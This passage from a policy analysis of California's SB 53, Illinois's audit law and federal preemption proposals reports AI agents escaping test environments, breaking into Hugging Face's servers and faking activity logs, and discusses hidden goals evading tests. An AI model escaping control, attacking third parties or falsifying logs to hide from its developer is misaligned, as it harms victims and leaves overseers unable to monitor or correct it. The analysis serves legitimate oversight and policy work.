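SB 53 allows all of this because it does not require a company to list what changed or to keep its framework as strong as before. xAI's June 2026 revision may be different, because Zhu found no explanation of any kind for it. The lack of a justification could violate SB 53 if xAI is a large frontier developer and uses this document to comply with the law, though Zhu does not allege a violation.

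The law also doesn't require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose rules on revisions closely follow SB 53's wording. It went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the first three. Readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot check it against the earlier texts. Anthropic has otherwise been more open than its competitors, as the only one that publishes marked-up copies of some revisions. Zhu recommends that the law require every developer to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

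### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the company had broken its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides.

OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it lacked definitive evidence that the model belonged there but could not rule it out. For models in this category, the framework calls for special safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI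 had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous," and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

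The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous.

A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the safeguards when the company released the model. If it did, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not would be a weak defense, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on misleading the public. OpenAI could still win if the text supports both readings. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

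This dispute shows that disclosure helps outsiders challenge a company but leaves them little they can do next. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model, and it got a detailed public answer within days. But the group had no access to OpenAI's tests and no right to sue, and OpenAI could cite its own unclear drafting as a defense. The audits that Wiener removed from SB 53 would have looked for unclear passages like this one, although only from 2030.

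### What stays confidential

The public can read the frameworks and the transparency reports on new models, but not incident reports, companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, or employees' reports to the attorney general, all of which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law. Companies submit the incident reports and risk summaries through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

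The first official information about how the law is working is due in January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three annual reports in its analysis of the bill:

- The Office of Emergency Services will report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The attorney general will report on whistleblowers' disclosures.
- The Department of Technology will recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

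The reports on incidents and whistleblowers must combine cases and remove names. Because most of the duties apply only to a few large companies, the state may have to leave out the details that would help others learn from an incident. Incidents that companies decide not to report will probably not appear at all.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could publish redacted versions of the internal risk summaries they already send to the state, which would add little work. Publication would not show whether the summaries are accurate, and the paper points out that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside can examine its models. It nevertheless argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators could later use against them. That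 deterrent depends on somebody eventually discovering that a developer misled people, which is hard without access to the models.

Even outsiders with good access may be unable to verify some safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and places SB 53 among those whose claims independent evaluators currently lack the access to check. Its main concern is that a model hiding a dangerous goal during testing can produce the same results as a model without one, so good test results cannot prove that the goal is absent.

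This is a sound warning about how to read transparency reports, but a weaker criticism of SB 53. The law requires companies to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals.

### Must a company report a break-in that injures nobody?

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased frontier model can hack. An AI agent, a program that uses the model to carry out a task on its own, escapes the test environment. It uses stolen passwords to break into another company's servers and copies some files. The clean-up costs $5 million, and nobody is injured.

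SB 53 requires a report only if the event fits one of its four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | How it applies here | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The agent took ordinary files. Even if it had taken model weights, nobody was injured. | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An autonomous cyberattack is the right type of event, but $5 million is only 0.5 percent of the $1 billion threshold. | No |
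| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | The developer lost control of the model, but nobody was injured. | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | This depends on how the agent escaped and whether it hid what it was doing. | Possibly |

The deception category applies only if a model deceives its own developer and does so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that breaks into a company with stolen passwords has deceived that company, which is not enough. If it also falsified its activity logs to hide the escape from its developer, it would meet both of these conditions.

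The deception must also take place outside a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models hacked Hugging Face in July, but a test of hacking ability is not designed to find out whether a model will falsify its logs. A developer should therefore not be able to rely on the exclusion if a model falsifies its logs during such a test.

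The hardest condition is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and could argue that a $5 million break-in reveals little about the chance of a disaster two hundred times as costly. A critic could reply that a model able to escape, hide its tracks and attack a stranger's computers has most of the abilities needed for a much worse attack.

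California officials faced a similar question after the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. This conclusion is easy to understand for the three categories that require injury or catastrophic harm, but less obvious for deception, because the research nonprofit METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. METR and another group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August, after Snow had testified, but the office may have already known about the logs and decided that they did not show a materially higher risk.

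A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at AI companies. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop or a leaked customer list. It is harder to defend when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both behaviors.

The public still learned of the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it, and OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, and none of these events triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, OpenAI also voluntarily announced that an upcoming model had reached a critical danger threshold for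 cyberattacks. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report this to the state.

When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what others can investigate. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to records covering only 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, well before that period began. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had responded. KQED pointed out that nobody knows how many other companies have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

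From January 2027, New York's law will treat an ordinary break-in the same way as California's, because its final version uses California's list of incidents. If the agent falsified its logs and this showed a materially higher risk, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, instead of California's 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made a report harder to avoid, because its broader list included a model acting on its own, even if nobody was hurt.

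MultiState describes Illinois's definitions as nearly identical to the other two states', so its law will probably have the same gap. The yearly audits that begin in 2028 might reveal such an event if the company's framework covers how to respond to one.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, might have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener told Mission Local he believed it would have, because the bill offered the state several ways to act, though he has an obvious interest in defending it. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits from 2026, so an auditor might at least have examined OpenAI's safeguards without needing the company's permission.

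### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an SB 53 report to begin investigating OpenAI. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. By the end of September, Bonta had announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

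California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading its customers and the public about how well it controlled those models. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

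The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its title page, and SB 53 is not one of them:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It covers companies of every kind.
- **Public nuisance law** deals with conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large. It lets the state ask a court to make the responsible party remove the danger.

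Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its unsafe practices, fix the danger they create, and pay civil penalties. Barmann describes the money as damages, but the complaint's title refers to penalties, which go to the government, not to the victims.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company takes such misbehavior seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office. In the statement Barmann quotes, he did not dispute the figure of 80 incidents. Similar failures at other companies may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they do not refute the accusation that it misled the public about those precautions.

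The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices allows it to rely on violations of other laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, ignoring them could also violate SB 53. But the opening of the complaint, which sets out the main accusations, does not mention SB 53.

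The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. Nobody has to be injured for a public nuisance to exist, and he does not have to show that an incident could have caused $1 billion in damage. A court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides only for fines. Even the fines could be larger. The Unfair Competition Law's standard maximum is just $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer separately. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 customers, the maximum would be:

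10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

That is 25 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The drawback is that no statute tells an AI developer in advance what counts as a nuisance or an unfair way to test a model, so Bonta has to persuade a court that these old rules cover a new kind of accident. Opponents of SB 1047 complained about similar legal uncertainty, and California's companies face it even though Newsom vetoed that bill.

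A state can bring such a case without a disclosure law. Florida has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed what Barmann describes as a similar lawsuit against OpenAI in June. He argued that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

Disclosure can still make these cases easier to win. To show that a company misled the public, the state needs to know what the company promised, and a framework or transparency report puts those promises in writing. SB 53 has been much less useful for finding out what the company did. The law did not automatically give the state a report of each of the 80 losses of control. Bonta's office got the number from OpenAI during its investigation, and he complains in the lawsuit that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

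### The Carnegie report's advice

Six days before Bonta sued, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a "critical first step" and argue that California's early decisions about it will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They highlight decisions such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information.

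Three problems arose in SB 53's first year. Outsiders have no official list of the companies it covers, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant, and officials decided that an AI system's attack on another company did not have to be reported.

Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen outside testing, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make the technology advance much faster than regulators can respond. They describe SB 53's approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims." That description gives the law Newsom signed too much credit, because the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the companies, and nobody has to audit them.

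The guide is not an independent evaluation. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report that recommended the "trust but verify" approach. Since finishing their work on the guide, several other contributors have joined companies the law regulates or the agency that carries it out. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the guide's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Readers should know about these moves, though they do not show that anyone's advice was biased, and Chen's could help an emergency agency understand a technical subject.

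Their call for better incident reporting is more persuasive because they support the law and had a reason to defend it. Fixing the problem will probably take new legislation. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs," but the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the law's definitions of the models and companies it applies to, and does not have to consider whether the list of reportable incidents is too short.

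## Have stronger laws followed?

Somewhat stronger laws have followed. In July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois enacted a law that copies most of it and adds a yearly outside audit. In September, California enacted two laws that create a system for recognizing and supervising AI auditors, but they don't require any developer to hire one. None of these three laws sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet. SB 53's wording clearly helped Illinois, but there is little sign that anything companies disclosed under SB 53 persuaded legislators to go further.

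### The stepping-stone argument

People who see disclosure as a stepping stone expect one law to make the next one easier to pass. Their argument has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure creates a record | Companies publish or report facts that outsiders did not have before |
| The record shows gaps | Legislators cite those facts when they propose a stricter rule |
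| Officials gain skill | Agency staff use the reports to recommend specific changes, and legislators adopt them |
| Companies build compliance staff | Companies can meet a new rule with people and procedures they already have |
| The next law costs less to pass | A stricter bill passes faster than the first one did, or meets weaker opposition |

A stronger law can also follow for unrelated reasons, such as a frightening accident, so the order of events proves little.

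By December 2026, there was only weak evidence for the first three steps. The published frameworks gave outsiders a record, which the Midas Project used in its complaint against OpenAI. But the Hugging Face attack itself exposed the year's clearest gap, which was that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California's officials will not publish their first reports on incidents and whistleblowers until January 2027, so legislators have had no official findings to act on.

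There is better evidence that companies have built up the staff and procedures. Latham & Watkins told developers in a July client alert, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), that compliance programs built for California and New York should need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois before the audits begin. The evidence is strongest for the last step, and nearly all of it comes from Illinois.

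### What Illinois copied and what it added

SB 315, officially the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, and requires frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. It adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations, and requirement that large developers file a statement with the state. Illinois requires developers to renew that statement every year instead of every two.

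The yearly audit is the Illinois law's main addition, but two smaller ones have received less attention. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can use software to compare them. A company may also follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois law, but only if that rule includes audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. California allows a similar substitution only for incident reports.

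The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when companies must start filing statements, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The delay matters little for frameworks, since California already requires the same companies to publish one, but it means nobody will see an audit report before 2028. The law sets no deadline for the first auditors to finish.

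### How the audit works

A large developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety, but the state doesn't approve or license auditors. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

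Suppose a company's framework promises four weeks of testing for biological weapons risks before every release, but the company stops after two weeks on its latest model. The auditor can demand the test records and anything else it reasonably needs, although the company may require it to read them on site and forbid copying. The auditor's report must describe the shortfall, explain why it happened and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework.

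Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law gives these officials no right to the full version, even on request. It does exempt unredacted copies from public records requests if they reach the state, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

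The attorney general could then sue the company for breaking its framework and seek up to $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. The same limits apply to a company that skips its audit.

If the framework had promised only two weeks of testing, the auditor would have had nothing to report. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, making the same point. He said a company could do everything in its plan "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." He wants the next law to have outsiders judge how dangerous a model is and whether it is ready for release.

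The audit covers the company's framework, its transparency reports, its confidential summaries of risks from internal use and its compliance with the ban on misleading statements, though most descriptions mention only the framework. It does not cover the section of the law that requires companies to report incidents. An auditor who discovered an unreported break-in would have to include it in the audit report only if the company had also failed to follow the incident procedures in its framework.

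### The missing audit standards

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Like OpenAI, the bill's backers in the legislature hoped that similar laws in the three states would amount to a national standard. Dougherty reported that the backers estimated these states have about 40 percent of the country's AI market but only 20 percent of its population.

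TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Those exist for company accounts but not yet for the safety of frontier models.

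Linero's objection applies to only part of an auditor's work. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI safety to check whether a company published the reason for a change within 30 days, or ran a test it had promised to run. Vague promises are harder to audit because the auditor has to decide what counts as keeping them. But the company wrote those promises, and it can make the audit less subjective by making its framework more specific.

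The shortage of auditors is a more practical problem. Latham & Watkins warned that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law to create a market for auditors before 2028. That is plausible because the law guarantees customers, though there may be only a handful of them. The center also suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

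### California's auditor laws

California started from the other end. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about who may audit AI systems and how:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Senator Jerry McNerney | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |
| What it sets up | A way for the state to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" | A public registry of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct |
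| Deadline | Criteria and procedures by January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029 |
| Must auditors take part? | No | Yes, to sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law |
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No |

Both laws give the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. Under SB 813, the agency will judge applicants on their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers build and release models without an audit, and McNerney's office calls the system voluntary.

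AB 1405 is stricter about auditors' conduct than Illinois's rules. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not review its own work, or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role in the subject of that audit as the client's employee. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. Illinois has no such specific rules, so someone who left a developer's safety team in June could audit that team in September, as long as they had no financial interest in the company and the report disclosed the conflict.

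Only SB 813 amounts to certifying auditors. Under AB 1405, auditors register with the state and list their own qualifications, and the state must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors give their reports to the client, which does not have to publish them. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading, at least for frontier models.

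SB 813 does give developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is much weaker than the protection in the bill's April 2025 version, which would have given developers immunity from civil liability for harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

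California's criteria for expert auditors are due on January 1, 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, and California's registry comes a year later. The first companies to hire auditors under the Illinois law will probably have to choose them without the help of either. It is also unclear whether an Illinois audit carried out in San Francisco would fall under AB 1405, because the definition refers only to compliance with "state law."

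California did impose mandatory audits on a different group of companies that month. SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners, and lets children harmed by violations sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 10, so he was evidently willing to accept outside audits and new liability in a law about children. This suggests that a fixed objection to either is less likely to explain why the frontier AI laws lack them.

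### Did SB 53 lead to these laws?

SB 53 helped Illinois by providing a text that another governor had signed and companies were already following. Its effect on SB 315's audit requirement is much harder to find. SB 1047 included an audit requirement in 2024, and so did SB 53 until Wiener removed it. Daniel Didech, SB 315's House sponsor, had already included audits in another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The idea of requiring audits therefore did not depend on SB 53's first results, and SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when Illinois legislators voted in May 2026.

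The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the Illinois vote either, because it happened two months after the vote. Growing AI capabilities may have played a part. At the signing, Didech alluded to Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model, and said that the country had already seen an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Dougherty's account of the ceremony does not connect any of these examples to a disclosure under SB 53.

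California's auditor bills are older than SB 53's transparency rules. AB 1405 stalled in committee on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Cost may have been one reason it stalled. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The two bills were moving forward as a pair by June 22, 2026, when the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, wrote in support of both. This was before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

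The attack may still have helped the two laws at the end. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked them to OpenAI's disclosures about its agents and to policymakers' growing reluctance to let AI companies assess themselves. McNerney also cited alarming AI news from the week of the signing and the advice of Newsom's experts (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

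But SB 813 became weaker over the summer, when it should have become stronger if the incidents had been the main force behind it. The mid-2026 version would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more demanding one for best practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no commission and leaves the agency to set criteria for auditors, not for AI models. The Senate accepted that version 37 to 0.

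SB 53 did contribute something that the incidents could not, because it created California's first requirement for frontier developers to have a safety framework. AB 1405 regulates audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor can now compare a company's conduct with a framework that the company must legally follow. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have the framework requirement, the rules for auditors and perhaps some experienced firms, so the bill could be short. This is the most convincing version of the stepping-stone argument, and it depends less on what companies disclose than on the legal requirements that a disclosure law creates for later laws to build on.

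### What older disclosure laws led to

The best-known American precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, but it did not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency published the figures.

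The inventory's first figures came out in 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that the publicly traded companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall may not be real, since factories estimated their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured pollution.

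Stricter rules followed in 1990, when Congress listed 189 toxic air pollutants and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit factories' emissions of them. The EPA had regulated only seven in the previous 20 years. The Toxics Release Inventory had just shown that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, the kind of evidence that the second step of the argument requires. The inventory was not the only cause, because the 1990 law also addressed acid rain and smog and had President George H. W. Bush's support.

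Data breach laws are a closer match for SB 53, because they also began in California and spread from state to state. California passed the first in 2002, requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Every state had a similar law by 2018. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

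Breach notification laws spread nationwide, but stronger rules followed unevenly. California began requiring reasonable security for personal data in 2005, and Massachusetts brought in much more detailed rules in 2010. Many other states required only notification for years, so a company's duty to protect data depended on where its customers lived. Congress never passed a general breach law.

The pollution inventory's figures could be compared across factories because a pound of benzene is the same everywhere. A local newspaper could rank the worst polluters in its county, and Congress could add up the total. Disclosures under frontier AI laws are harder to compare because developers choose their own tests and danger levels, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "medium." Illinois's machine-readable summaries will make the documents easier to collect, but the results won't be comparable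 unless companies or a regulator agree on what to measure.

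## Could disclosure become the most that governments require?

Disclosure could become the most that governments require, mainly if Congress passes a modest federal law and bars states from passing stronger ones. Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require more than any state law does, but it would also stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

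In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, an article for Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute, Nebhnani writes that disclosure is a ceiling if it changes nobody's behavior and leads to no action by regulators, and a beginning if officials interpret what they receive and use it to build stronger rules. Even if Congress doesn't interfere, several things could keep officials from doing so.

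### Satisfied lawmakers and easy promises

A legislator who has passed an AI safety law can take credit for it, and colleagues can tell campaigners that the state already has one. The best evidence that this could keep stronger rules from passing is Wiener's remark in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. That evidence is weak, since a sponsor might reasonably wait to see how a two-month-old law works.

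Nebhnani found the same retreat to disclosure in California's rules on companion chatbots. One 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have let the state keep these chatbots from children unless the chatbots were proven safe. The law that California adopted, SB 243, mainly requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, with extra protections for users they know to be minors. But the next year California went beyond disclosure and required independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Supporters of the chatbot rules could point to particular teenagers who had come to harm, which supporters of rules on catastrophic risk cannot easily do.

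The state laws do not seem to have settled the question in Congress either. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI development, though not necessarily quickly.

A more serious problem is that developers can make promises that are easy to keep. Zhu compared frameworks and found that most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and SB 53 permits all of these changes. Compliance audits could even encourage vague promises, because they make it riskier to break a specific promise but hardly affect a vague one. The obvious remedy is for the government to set a minimum that every framework must meet. The FRONTIER Act would do this, but none of the three state laws does.

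### Can anyone check what companies disclose?

David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told Nebhnani that SB 53's effectiveness would depend on whether California's Office of Emergency Services, Department of Justice and Department of Technology could evaluate the reports they receive. Nebhnani wants these agencies to compare companies' risk assessments with independent benchmarks and order further testing where needed. SB 53 gives them no power to order tests, so better-trained staff would solve only part of the problem.

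Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It scores SB 53 from 0 ("absent") to 3 on each of ten principles. The law gets three 2s, five 1s and two 0s, for a total of 11 out of 30. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions," while catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

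The total score is less informative than it looks because the two zeros are for data stewardship and explainability, which were never the purpose of SB 53. The law also requires companies to disclose some results, not just intentions. But the complaint about verification is sound.

New York's industry-funded office and Illinois's audits partly address this concern, and both show that states can add better checks to a disclosure law later. They would be of little use if Congress preempted them before they began.

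### What the White House could do alone

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. His December executive order sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). According to CSIS, the order created a task force to sue states and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws." In its July AI Action Plan, the administration had recommended a similar funding policy and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work.

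The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and Congress had passed no frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. A state can also choose to keep its law and lose the funding.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after the order, SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists political pressure as the administration's third tool, alongside executive orders and federal preemption. Only pressure has clearly succeeded, in Utah, where Republican leaders could decline to hold a vote. The administration has therefore had more success keeping a state from adopting a disclosure law than keeping states from passing stricter laws.

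The federal government has also gone beyond disclosure. The June 2026 order on reviewing new models was voluntary, but ten days later the government issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a U.S. citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. No state law discussed here allows anything like that. But an emergency directive does not set safety requirements for future models in advance, and a president can withdraw it at any time.

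### The Great American AI Act

Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just offered one, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4 with two more members from each party.

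The bipartisan federal draft's rules for frontier developers resembled SB 53's. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that they would also have to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models and report accidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

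The draft went further than any state on audits. The federal center would license independent verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire one. According to a bill summary that Cybersecurity Dive quoted, these verifiers would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Illinois's auditors will not judge adequacy.

In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized," but Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarking. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said only that the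 wording could preempt the three frontier laws.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill took the current floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling." This criticism is a little too strong, since states could have started again after three years. But the pause would have lasted longer than the whole history of these state laws, which spans the 29 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of Illinois's law.

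Carson's group ran advertisements against the preemption clause in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the clause. Some conservatives opposed it too, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner reported. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised against passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step."

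### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the same six members introduced a revised version of the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The table compares it with the June draft.

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
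| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers judge both compliance and adequacy | A yearly compliance audit, plus licensed verifiers who judge adequacy at the very largest companies |
| Power to halt a model | None reported | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
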